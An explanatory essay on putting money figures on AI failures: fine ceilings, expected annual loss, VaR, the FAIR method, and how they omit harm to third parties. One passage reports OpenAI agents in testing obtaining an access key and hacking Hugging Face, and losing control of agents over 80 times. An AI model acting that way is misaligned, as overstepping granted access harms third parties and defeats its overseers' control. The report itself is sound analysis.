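# Putting a price on AI failures: fine ceilings, expected losses and insurance premiums, and what they leave out

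## What it means to state an AI failure as a sum of money

An exposure figure is the risk that an AI failure poses to one organisation, expressed as a sum of money. Companies that build or use AI increasingly describe the risk of its misbehaviour this way. To get the figure, they look up the largest fine the law permits, calculate an expected annual loss, or use the price of insurance. Most of the method comes from banking and insurance, where people have long put prices on fraud, lawsuits and broken systems. The figure covers the organisation's own money, and how well it reflects the damage to anyone else depends on what happens between the misbehaviour and the payment.

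### From failure to harm to loss

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline sells reduced fares to people who travel after a death in the family. According to the site's chatbot, customers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, as long as they did so within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was false, and the page linked in the chatbot's reply gave the real policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights that should have cost C$979.48, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). In February 2023 an airline representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still gave no refund. A year later the tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered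 the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages and the rest in interest and fees.

The failure here is the system's false answer. The harm is that someone is worse off as a result. Moffatt was short C$650.88 and spent fifteen months trying to get it back. The loss is what the organisation pays or forgoes. During those fifteen months Air Canada paid Moffatt nothing and, if anything, gained from the failure, since it was holding the overpaid fare. If Moffatt had given up after the February email, the harm would have remained and the airline would have had nothing to pay. Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and rejected it. If a legal system accepted that argument, companies would not have to pay for the harm their chatbots' answers caused any customer. Courts have not taken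 that approach. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) reports that courts, regulators and insurers are holding businesses financially responsible for policies that chatbots invent.

A failure may also cause no harm. If Moffatt had read the policy page before paying, the same false answer would have harmed nobody.

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 wrong answers about refunds in a year. A hundred customers act on them and overpay by 650 each, and five of those customers press a claim and recover 810 each, including interest and fees. That makes 1,000 failures, 65,000 of harm and 4,050 in payments. The company can correctly enter 4,050 in its risk register, but nobody could work out the other two numbers from that entry.

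Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, put the chain into a formula:

E[Loss] = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

F is a failure, H a harm, S the severity of the harm, and A the degree of automation on a scale from 0 to 1. The middle factor is the chance that a failure causes harm, given how far the system acts without a human check. A kill switch or a compulsory approval step lowers that factor without making the model more accurate. The formula assumes that harm comes only from failures and that the failure rate does not depend on how much the company automates. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later framework for evaluating deployed AI systems, drops the first assumption because people also come to harm through misuse, as when a fraudster uses a working voice-cloning tool, and through systems that behave exactly as their makers intended.

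Srivastava and Sah allow severity in the formula to be measured in money, patient harm, traffic deaths or violations of civil liberties. The formula therefore gives an expected harm. Converting that to an exposure figure requires a factor the formula lacks, the share of the harm that the organisation ends up paying for. In the chatbot example, that share is about 6%.

A company's own losses can make up close to 100% of the damage from a failure. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed software with a configuration error that reactivated dormant code, and it lost $440 million of its own money in 45 minutes. Knight had nearly exhausted its capital by the time its staff stopped the system, and the company later passed to a new owner. Because Knight bore most of the damage itself, a good internal estimate of its exposure would have captured most of it.

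The share can also be close to zero, or unsettled for months. In July 2026 news broke that OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI had been testing two models with some of their safety restrictions relaxed, and an agent obtained an access key and used it to reach further into Hugging Face's systems. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, chose not to sue. He asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million worth of computing power for researchers to build defences. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July, according to Constantin's *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (2026). If the matter had ended there, Hugging Face would have borne almost all the costs of the attack.

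A separate suit in September asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI said the suit had no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). In November California's attorney general sued for civil penalties, alleging that 700 agents had carried out 17,600 actions over two and a half days. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that in such cases the hacked company pays for the cleanup. Civil penalties would not change that, since they go to public funds. The attack was over by July, but in November OpenAI's loss from it could still turn out to be almost nothing or a large penalty. The size of that loss depended on choices by Delangue, the attorney general and the courts, none of which changed what the agents had done.

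The same complaint hints at how many failures never get that far. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, California alleges that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When engineers stop an agent inside the test environment, the failure causes no harm, so it will not appear in a record of payments.

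### Private loss and social loss

Economists distinguish private loss, which the responsible organisation bears, from social loss, which is the total that everyone bears. If an agent destroys data that other firms must spend 10 million to rebuild, and its developer settles for 2 million, the private loss is 2 million and the social loss is 10 million. The settlement shifts 2 million of the loss from the victims to the developer without changing the total.

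However, a company can take a good deal of money from its customers through a faulty system, and do them real harm, while the social loss in this strict sense stays small. Moffatt's overpaid fare was Air Canada's gain, so the two cancel out, and the social loss is only the time and effort that both sides and the tribunal put into the dispute. In such cases, the company's private loss may be smaller still, or negative.

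### One number for an uncertain year

Nobody knows next year's losses, so an exposure figure also needs a rule for turning a spread of possible losses into one number. Suppose a company faces 1,000 equally likely versions of next year. In 900 of them it loses nothing. In 90 it loses 10 million, in nine it loses 100 million, and in one it loses 2 billion. Each loss comes from a single event.

Frequency is how often loss events happen, here 100 times in 1,000 years, or 0.1 a year. Severity is how much each one costs, here 38 million on average. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss of 3.8 million a year, which is the probability-weighted average over all possible years. In most years the company will lose nothing, and very occasionally it will lose much more than 3.8 million, but it will never lose that amount itself.

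Two other measures describe losses in the bad years. Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that the company has only a small, stated probability of exceeding. At the 99% level, the company exceeds it in one year in a hundred on average. In the example, this VaR is 10 million, because only ten of the 1,000 years are worse. Expected shortfall is the average loss in those ten years, which is 290 million (nine losses of 100 million and one of 2 billion).

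*Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* (2026) provides a simulation that illustrates the measures on less artificial data. It models what downtime and delayed products would cost several large companies, with 200,000 simulated outcomes for each. One company, called Bank A, is a bank.

| Measure | Meaning | Thousand-year example | Bank A in *Restraint-Induced Loss in Software-Intensive Enterprises* |
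|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Average over all outcomes | 3.8 million | $464 million |
| VaR, 99% | Loss that only 1 outcome in 100 exceeds | 10 million | $1,226 million |
| Expected shortfall, 99% | Average of the outcomes worse than that | 290 million | $1,537 million |

Bank A could truthfully put its exposure at $464 million or at more than three times that. Its two bad-year measures are close, but in the thousand-year example one is 29 times the other, because VaR does not reflect how bad the worst years are. If the single worst year cost 20 billion instead of 2 billion, the 99% VaR would still be 10 million.

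An expected loss is also easy to confuse with a loss that has happened. Srivastava and Sah confuse the two when they set the $440 million that Knight Capital lost equal to P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million, where P(F) is the chance of failure and $500 million is their estimate of the most Knight could have lost. They conclude that each software deployment had a 98% chance of failing, but a single loss can't establish that probability. If the true chance had been 1%, the expected loss beforehand would have been $4.5 million, and Knight could still have lost $440 million.

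Even the frequency of failures needs careful estimation when an AI agent takes many steps on its own. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) gives the chance of at least one harmful action in T steps as 1 − (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance that any single step is harmful. If h is one in 10,000, an agent that runs for 1,000 steps before anyone reviews its work has a 9.5% chance of doing something harmful, and one that runs for 2,000 steps has an 18.1% chance. (The paper says this chance grows faster than in proportion to the number of steps, but under its own formula it grows slightly slower.) Estimating h is harder than applying the formula, because harmful actions are rare, which leaves few records, and because attackers work to make past rates useless as a guide.

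Srivastava's *R-BED* permits VaR and expected shortfall only where a defensible distribution of losses supports them. Otherwise, an organisation should describe a severe but plausible scenario and estimate what it would lose, without attaching a probability. This scenario approach seems the right default for most AI products, because their loss history is short.

### What banks count, and who wants the figure

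*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also finds that the methods banks use for operational risk suit AI agents better than the methods they use for bad loans, which depend on stable default rates. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, defines operational risk in *OPE10 Definitions and application* as "the risk of loss resulting from inadequate or failed internal processes ..." or from external events. The definition includes legal risk, which covers fines, penalties, punitive damages and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. The older Basel II text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Operational Risk*, uses the same wording, although the Committee has since removed banks' internal models from this part of its capital rules.

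"Loss" in that definition means the bank's loss. If Air Canada were a bank, the C$812.02 would count, but Moffatt's fifteen months would not. Fares lost because travellers read about the case and booked with another airline would not count either, at least if one treats them as reputational damage.

Bank supervisors want a figure because they must decide how much capital a bank should hold against such losses. They also treat the subject as a test of management, and guidelines from the BIS, the Basel institution that hosts the Committee, describe sound operational risk management as a reflection of how effective the board and senior managers are. Insurers want a figure because they cannot sensibly quote a premium without estimating what they will pay out. In most companies, though, the request comes from the board or the finance department, and an industry has developed to supply these figures.

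*AI Exposure*, published by Kovrr, which sells risk-quantification software, defines AI exposure as the quantified financial impact an organisation faces from AI-related risks. The figure adds up regulatory penalties, business interruption, liability to third parties, and the costs of responding to incidents and fixing bias found after launch. Kovrr argues that boards and finance chiefs approve spending in financial terms, and that without a number the discussion gets no further than "we have policies". The argument has some merit. A finance director deciding whether to spend one million on monitoring an AI system or replacing old fire doors needs a common unit to compare them, and an assurance that someone is watching for bias does not provide one.

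Modulos, which sells AI governance software, offers a free estimate of expected annual loss in *What's Your AI Liability Right Now?*. The customer fills in a form for about three minutes, and an AI agent then spends five to seven minutes estimating how often incidents might occur and what each would cost. The estimate includes reputational harm, which the Basel definition excludes, so two figures for the same company can differ even if they use the same probabilities. Modulos promises a 90% confidence interval but describes it as the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile, which would cover 80%. Modulos says the estimate leaves out existential risks, effects that compound over several years, and harms that nobody can quantify financially. Its example of the last is privacy violations "beyond regulatory fines", so the estimate counts only the fine for a privacy breach.

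The word "exposure" can also mislead, because in banking and insurance it often means the whole amount at risk. Srivastava warns that this nominal exposure "is not a loss estimate". A lender whose AI system is involved in loans worth 2 billion may expect to lose only a small fraction of that through the system's errors.

The worked examples use an invented firm with a yearly turnover of 2 billion, equity worth 50 billion and an AI product with 50 million users. Amounts are in dollars or euros, depending on the case. The firm's turnover is 40 per user and its equity is 1,000 per user. A failure that costs every user 40 therefore does damage equal to the firm's yearly turnover. If it costs every user more than 1,000, the damage exceeds the firm's equity, which is the most its shareholders can lose.

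## The largest possible fine as a measure of risk

The fine ceiling, the largest penalty a law permits for a breach, is the quickest exposure figure to produce. Calculating it requires only the text of the law and the company's turnover, with no loss history or probabilities. For the example firm, which has a turnover of 2 billion, the highest ceiling in the European Union's AI Act is 140 million.

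### How the law sets a ceiling

Some legislators write a ceiling as a fixed sum and others as a share of turnover. The AI Act uses both, and for most companies the higher of the two applies:

ceiling = max(fixed sum, percentage × worldwide turnover in the previous financial year)

The Act bans a few practices outright, and for these the fixed sum is €35 million and the percentage is 7%. The example firm's ceiling is therefore €140 million, since the higher amount applies. For breaches of most other duties, the figures are €15 million and 3%, which gives a ceiling of €60 million. For supplying misleading information to the authorities, they are €7.5 million and 1%, which gives €20 million. The fixed sums and percentages appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act with the changes that took effect on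 27 July 2026.

A separate rule covers general-purpose models, such as those behind the big chatbots. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission itself can fine their providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, if it finds that they acted intentionally or negligently. The example firm's ceiling is again €60 million.

The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), works the same way. The upper tier, with a ceiling of €20 million or 4% of turnover, covers breaches of the law's basic principles and of people's rights over their data. The lower tier, with a ceiling of €10 million or 2%, covers breaches of duties such as securing data and reporting leaks on time. For the example firm, the ceilings are €80 million and €40 million.

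In nearly all these tiers, the fixed sum and the percentage meet at a turnover of 500 million. Above that, the ceiling rises in proportion to turnover. Below it, the AI Act's ceilings can jump sharply between categories of company. Small and medium-sized enterprises get the lower of the two amounts, so one with a turnover of 40 million faces at most 2.8 million for a banned practice. The 2026 amendments extended this relief to somewhat larger firms, called small mid-caps, but not for banned practices. A mid-cap with a turnover of 100 million therefore faces up to 35 million for the same offence, over twelve times as much on two and a half times the turnover. The rule for general-purpose models has no relief for small companies, so a start-up with a turnover of 10 million could in principle owe 15 million.

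The maximum fine also depends on when a rule takes effect. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries the 7% ceiling. The amendments postponed the duties for most "high-risk" systems, which include tools for screening job applicants, until December 2027. Until then, the AI Act's ceiling for breaching those duties is effectively zero, however badly a screening tool treats applicants, although other laws may still apply.

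### Ceilings for catastrophic-risk duties

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act deal with much larger harms. Both define a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve certain kinds of event, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The penalties apply to developers that have revenue above $500 million and train models using the most computing power. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents.

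California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which put the act into its final form, also allows $1,000 for each day a developer fails to file a required disclosure statement. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state began registering developers in November. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models that takes effect in 2027, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

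If the example firm's product were a large enough model to fall under all these laws, its ceilings would be as follows.

| Breach | Ceiling in law | Example firm |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, banned practice | €35 million or 7% | 140 million |
| GDPR, basic principles and people's rights | €20 million or 4% | 80 million |
| AI Act, most other duties, such as marking AI-made images | €15 million or 3% | 60 million |
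| AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | 60 million |
| GDPR, data security and reporting of leaks | €10 million or 2% | 40 million |
| AI Act, misleading the authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | 20 million |
| RAISE Act, framework, statements and incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million | 1 million, then 3 million |
| SB 53, framework, statements and incident reports | $1 million per violation | 1 million |

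The firm's upper GDPR ceiling is 80 times its California ceiling. Because the American ceilings are fixed sums, the gap widens with turnover, from about 20 to 1 at 500 million to 4,000 to 1 at 100 billion. To reach the firm's GDPR ceiling, California's attorney general would have to prove 80 violations and New York's would have to prove 28.

Comparing EU fines with Californian ones is a little unfair, since European and American legislators write penalties differently. Within the EU the gap is much smaller. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale accidents and misuse. The maximum fine for neglecting that duty is 60 million for the example firm, less than the 80 million for using personal data unlawfully but more than the 40 million for failing to secure it.

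Whether California's privacy act has a higher fine ceiling than SB 53 depends on how a court counts violations. The privacy act allows a little over $2,600 for each unintentional violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million. But if each affected consumer counts as one violation, the privacy ceiling passes $1 million at about 376 people, and for a million people it is over $2.6 billion. In practice the amounts are far lower. In 2025 the health website Healthline settled a case under the privacy act for $1.55 million.

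Maximum fines are generally higher for privacy breaches than for breaches of catastrophic-risk duties. The gap is huge in comparisons across the Atlantic and for large privacy breaches within California. Within the EU it is modest, and for security lapses the privacy maximum is the lower of the two.

### Ranking failures by their ceilings

A company that ranked its possible failures by the largest possible fine would put sexual deepfakes first and unlawful use of personal data second. Forgetting to put a machine-readable mark on AI-made pictures would tie for third with releasing a general-purpose model without properly assessing whether it could help someone cause a disaster, at 60 million each. Concealing a fatal loss of control from the California authorities would come last, at 1 million. The EU rule would probably also apply to the model involved, raising the ceiling to 60 million, but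 only if the company sold the model in Europe.

Part of the trouble is that the ceilings apply to breaches of legal duties rather than to failures themselves. Neither American law sets a penalty for causing a catastrophe. A developer that followed its own framework and reported on time could contribute to a thousand deaths without owing anything under either penalty clause. In California, a developer that failed to report the deaths would owe at most $1 million for that violation, which is 0.1% of the smallest property damage that counts as catastrophic.

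Some failures carry no fine under any of these laws. Air Canada's chatbot gave a false answer about refunds, which is neither a banned AI practice nor a misuse of personal data. Its ceiling in the table would therefore be zero, although consumer protection law might set another. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Under that law, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A developer that used SB 53 to estimate its exposure to such an attack would have entered zero, even though California is now seeking civil penalties from OpenAI.

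The ceiling also doesn't depend on how many people a breach harms, or how badly. If a GDPR breach costs each of the example firm's 50 million users one cent, the harm is half a million, and if it costs each of them 100, the harm is 5 billion. The ceiling is 80 million in both cases. The AI Act lists the number of people affected and the damage they suffered among the matters that authorities should consider where appropriate when setting a fine, but neither can raise the fine above the ceiling.

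### What the ceiling does not limit

A ceiling limits one penalty from one authority, so a company's total fines can exceed it. Clearview AI, an American company, built a face-recognition database from photographs on the internet. In 2022 the Italian, Greek and French privacy regulators each fined it €20 million, the full fixed-sum ceiling under the GDPR. Clearview had no office in the EU, so it could not use the GDPR's system of dealing with a single lead regulator. In 2023 the French regulator added €5.2 million because Clearview had not complied with its order.

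The AI Act tells national authorities to take account of fines that others have already imposed for the same conduct, but it does not set a combined ceiling. If an agent built on the example firm's general-purpose model leaked personal data, the firm could be fined up to 80 million under the GDPR and up to 60 million under the AI Act. Courts might well object to two full penalties for the same act, but the firm would be assuming that they will if it put its exposure at only 80 million.

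Penalties that accrue daily have no natural maximum. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists periodic penalty payments among the powers that the 2026 amendments give the Commission's AI Office. Mills's *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (2026) reports that Senators Schatz and Warner introduced a US bill in September 2026 that would allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, a year-long violation could cost about $91 million.

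A firm may also have to pay victims, separately from any fine. The AI Act is now one of the EU laws under which approved organisations can sue on behalf of groups of consumers. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave existing rights and remedies in place, although the RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue. Private claims can be far larger than fines. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is more than ten times the example firm's highest fine ceiling.

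A company may also have to pay for repairs or stop selling the product. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Suppose the example firm makes a quarter of its sales, 500 million a year, from its AI product in the EU. An order to withdraw the product would cost it about 1.4 million in sales a day, and after 44 days the lost sales would exceed the 60 million ceiling. When the Irish regulator imposed its record GDPR fine on Meta in 2023, it also ordered Meta to stop sending Europeans' data to the United States, which threatened a large part of the company's European business.

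*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) reports explicit responses to the incident in 6,893 of 9,705 news articles about AI incidents. Many of these responses didn't fit an existing classification of ways to reduce AI risk, built from published frameworks, so the paper adds four categories. One is for corrective and restrictive actions, such as limiting a system or its features, and another is for legal and regulatory enforcement. A fine ceiling covers only part of the enforcement category. News coverage favours dramatic cases, so the articles can't establish how often a typical failure leads to a restriction.

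### How close actual fines come to the ceiling

The ceiling leaves out many costs and greatly overstates the one it includes, the fine itself. The GDPR provides the best evidence for this, because regulators have been issuing fines under it since 2018. By March 2025, a public tracker run by the law firm CMS listed about 2,250 fines totalling some €5.65 billion. The ten largest made up about €4.4 billion. The mean fine was about €2.5 million, or roughly €550,000 without the ten largest.

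The median fine must be lower still. Half of the fines, more than 1,100, are at or above the median. Excluding the top ten, these total at most €1.2 billion, so the median cannot be much more than €1.1 million. It is probably in the tens of thousands of euros or less, because Spain's regulator issues more fines than any other and most of its fines are small.

Large companies have paid more, but seldom close to the maximum. The exception is Clearview, a small company whose ceiling was the fixed sum. The ceilings below for the three larger companies are approximate and based on their worldwide turnover in the year before the fine. Companies contested several of these fines in court.

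| Company and year | Fine | Ceiling | Share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2023 | €1.2 billion | €4.4 billion | 27% |
| Uber, 2024 | €290 million | €1.4 billion | 21% |
| Amazon, 2021 | €746 million | €13 billion | 6% |
| Clearview AI, 2022 (France) | €20 million | €20 million | 100% |

If a regulator treated the example firm as severely as Amazon or Meta, the fine would be between 5 million and 22 million, compared with a ceiling of 80 million. Even these amounts are too high for an ordinary breach, because they are based on some of the heaviest penalties on record. They also don't account for companies that broke the law and received no fine. The ceiling gives neither the chance of a fine nor its likely size, and both are needed to calculate an expected annual loss.

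The AI Act has hardly any record to compare, and as of early December 2026 no authority appears to have fined anyone under it. Authorities have been able to fine companies for banned practices since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. On 1 September the Commission sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, which Mills describes as the first enforcement actions under its new powers. Six weeks later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still called a set of incidents at AI labs the first test of the rules. AI fines may not follow the GDPR pattern, because the Commission will be dealing with a few very large companies, whereas most GDPR fines come from national regulators dealing with ordinary businesses.

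### Is the ceiling at least easy to check?

The best argument for using the ceiling is that anyone with the law and the company's accounts, such as an auditor, can reproduce the 140 million in a minute. An expected loss of 14 million would depend on dozens of guesses about frequency and severity, and the person making them may want a low answer. A board can also use the ceiling to determine whether a single fine could bankrupt the company. A fine of 140 million would take 0.28% of the example firm's equity, which is worth 50 billion, so the firm would survive it.

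The calculation is easy, but its inputs may be hard to determine. One input is turnover, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the GDPR ceiling depends on the turnover of the whole economic unit, which can include a parent company. If the example firm belonged to a group with a turnover of 100 billion, its upper GDPR ceiling would be 4 billion instead of 80 million. Competent lawyers may also disagree about which duty a failure would breach. Ceilings change too. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the 2026 amendment cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, so a risk register based on the earlier text would now overstate them tenfold. The defence still holds up well on this point, because these problems are smaller than that of estimating a probability from almost no data, and an auditor can see where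 they arise.

Defenders can also argue that fine ceilings reflect society's priorities. Elected legislators debated how severely to punish each breach, and a company has no obvious right to substitute its own ranking. This argument is fairly persuasive within a single law. The AI Act sets the maximum fine at 7% for banned practices, 3% for breaches of most other duties and 1% for misleading the authorities, and that order looks deliberate.

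The largest possible fine is a much less persuasive measure of risk when comparing different laws, because the sums often result from bargaining over something else. California's governor vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, which tied penalties to the cost of the computing used to train a model. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, they could reach 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model trained on $500 million of computing, the maximums would have been $50 million and $150 million. SB 53 itself began with a maximum of $10 million, and a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the cut to $1 million among its amendments. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. In New York the governor negotiated the penalties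 down, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest". The 90% cuts in the two states are unlikely to reflect an equal fall in catastrophic risk.

A low ceiling may also suit a law with a limited purpose. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that legislators can write better rules later. A $1 million penalty for failing to publish a document might be enough for that, particularly when the company also cares about its reputation with regulators. The sum is not California's estimate of how much a catastrophe matters, since the same statute uses that word only for incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

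## Calculating an expected annual loss

Unlike a fine ceiling, an expected annual loss accounts for how often the company is likely to pay. *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend* (2025) applies the measure to AI investments and calls it annual loss expectancy. The chatbot company with five refund claims a year can count them. For a product with few or no past incidents, the analyst has to build both the frequency and the severity from smaller estimates, and the result is only as reliable as those estimates.

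### From one decision to a year

Srivastava and Sah calculate the expected loss from a single decision by multiplying the chance of a failure, the chance that it causes harm and the average severity. Multiplying this by the number of decisions in a year gives the annual figure. Their example is a lender whose AI system assesses 1,000 loan applications a month. Something goes wrong in 3% of the assessments. With full automation, 85% of these failures go through unstopped, and each of those costs the lender $50,000 on average. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.85 × $50,000 = $1,275 per application, or $15.3 million a year. If staff review the larger approvals, only 15% of failures get through, and the expected loss falls to $2.7 million a year. The review costs $1.2 million a year, so the lender's net saving is $11.4 million.

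The formula assumes that only failures cause harm, that automation doesn't change the failure rate, and that the company loses nothing when there is no harm. The last assumption may not hold, because a company that catches a failure before it causes harm may still pay engineers to investigate it.

The lender can use 3% for both of its options only if the staff review leaves the failure rate unchanged. Srivastava and Sah concede that Knight Capital's heavy automation may itself have discouraged testing. They leave empirical testing of the formula to future work, which they think would need more than 500 incidents and the number of deployments those incidents came from. Without the number of deployments, nobody can tell whether 25 incidents mean a high or low failure rate.

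The $50,000 is the most worrying input. It covers only the lender's losses, in regulatory fines, legal costs and reputational damage, and the calculation applies it to all 306 harmful failures a year. If the failures are wrongful refusals, many of the applicants will never learn that the software made a mistake. If one refusal in twenty costs the lender $50,000 and the others cost it nothing, the average is $2,500 and the expected loss under full automation drops from $15.3 million to $765,000, though the applicants are no better off. The staff review would then save $630,000 a year and cost $1.2 million, so a lender that considered only its own losses would cancel it.

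### How FAIR works

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, splits the same calculation into more parts. It comes from computer security. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes it as a leading way to express risk in money in that field and notes that cyber insurers are pushing for such figures. The Open Group, a consortium that writes technology standards, publishes the definitions. Its 2021 standards still describe the method, since the 2025 update mainly added material on governance (Linford and Brouch, 2025, *Exciting Updates for the Open FAIR Body of Knowledge and Certification Program*).

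The analyst starts with the threat event frequency, which is how many times a year something acts on the company's systems or data in a way that could cause a loss. Threat events include attacks, errors and malfunctions, so they can include a model's own mistakes. The analyst then turns to vulnerability, the share of threat events that become loss events. A company with good records can observe this share directly. Otherwise, the analyst rates the attackers' capability and the strength of the defences on the same percentile scale, and vulnerability is the chance that capability exceeds strength.

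The cost of a loss event has two parts. Primary loss is the direct cost, such as lost working time or replacing equipment. Secondary loss is what the company pays because outsiders react, for example through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, and it has its own probability. The whole calculation is:

expected annual loss = threat events × vulnerability × (primary loss + chance of secondary loss × secondary loss)

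Analysts rarely know these inputs exactly, so they enter a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each. The range should contain the true value 90% of the time. To test this, the Open Group recommends that the analyst imagine choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. One pays if the true value falls within the range, and the other pays if a wheel stops on black, which covers 90% of its area. An analyst who would rather spin the wheel has made the range too narrow. Software then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each input from its range, calculates the loss for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the results is the expected loss, and their spread shows how much higher losses could be in a bad year.

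FAIR measures losses from the position of the "primary stakeholder", the party that owns the affected asset and bears the economic loss. For secondary loss, analysts following the standard estimate what the company will lose, "not the impact to Secondary Stakeholders". In the standard's example, a payment processor suffers a data breach and criminals then commit fraud against its customers. The calculation excludes the customers' losses. If the customers demand compensation, they are included as "Secondary Threat Agents", because they are now attacking the company's finances. Undetected events don't count as losses either, so a hiring tool could wrongly reject people for two years without adding anything to the company's loss record.

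*Risk Models as Mediating Artifacts* (2026) objects that FAIR includes values and relationships only if someone can translate them into money. That is correct, but FAIR also leaves out the defrauded customers' losses, which are already in money.

The FAIR Institute, which promotes the method, has adapted it to AI in a five-step version called FAIR-AIR, which Lebo presents in *A FAIR Artificial Intelligence (AI) Cyber Risk Playbook*. Lebo and Wan, in *New Case Study in AI Risk Quantification*, apply it to a case that the US Federal Trade Commission brought against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate consumer reviews. Two commissioners dissented, partly because they saw no proof of material harm. Lebo and Wan propose supporting the dissent with numbers, and suggest that if fewer than 1% of users reported problems, this would challenge the claim of harm. But Rytr's users were generating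 the reviews, and the people at risk were shoppers who might buy something because of a fake review and had no reason to know that Rytr existed. Users would have little reason to complain about a tool that wrote convincing fake reviews, so a low complaint rate among them would not show that shoppers were unharmed.

### A worked example

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, uses FAIR to estimate the financial loss from sabotage of an AI system. In the example, cybercriminals gain access to the data behind a system that ranks people for selection and alter it to favour men over women. Enríquez gives a range for each input. The last column below gives the PERT average, which is calculated by adding the minimum, four times the most likely value and the maximum, then dividing the total by six.

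| Input | Minimum | Most likely | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat events a year | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5.17 |
| Attackers' capability (percentile) | 20 | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Strength of defences (percentile) | 10 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Primary loss (productivity) | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 | $4,167 |
| Chance of secondary loss | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80% |
| Secondary loss (fines and judgments) | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 | $8,333 |

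The attackers' capability exceeds the defences in more than 99% of random draws from these ranges. Vulnerability is therefore about 1 and drops out of the calculation:

5.17 × ($4,167 + 0.8 × $8,333) ≈ $56,000

Enríquez's simulation of 1,000 years gives an average annual loss of $55,884, which readers can check to within about $100 on a pocket calculator. The simulation is useful for showing how much losses vary from year to year. The loss is below $30,743 in one year in ten and above $87,879 in another one in ten. All these figures look more exact than they are. The Open Group's rule is that a result should have no more significant digits than the least precise input, which would make the expected loss $60,000.

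Fines and judgments make up 61.5% of the total, and the company's lost productivity makes up the rest. The inputs don't include the losses of the women who were wrongly ranked. Suppose 20 women lose a job in each incident, and each loses $3,000 in pay before finding another. Their losses then total $310,000 a year, more than five times the $56,000 exposure figure. With 200 women per incident, their losses total $3.1 million, but the exposure figure stays the same unless the analyst also expects higher fines.

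Enríquez explains why the fines are there. Effects on people's rights and freedoms are hard to measure, so the analyst should study the "sanctioning psychology" of the authorities, who will have to estimate the damage in the end anyway. (An earlier example in the paper does take the applicant's side, and its consequence is missing out on a deserved job. The final figure takes the company's.)

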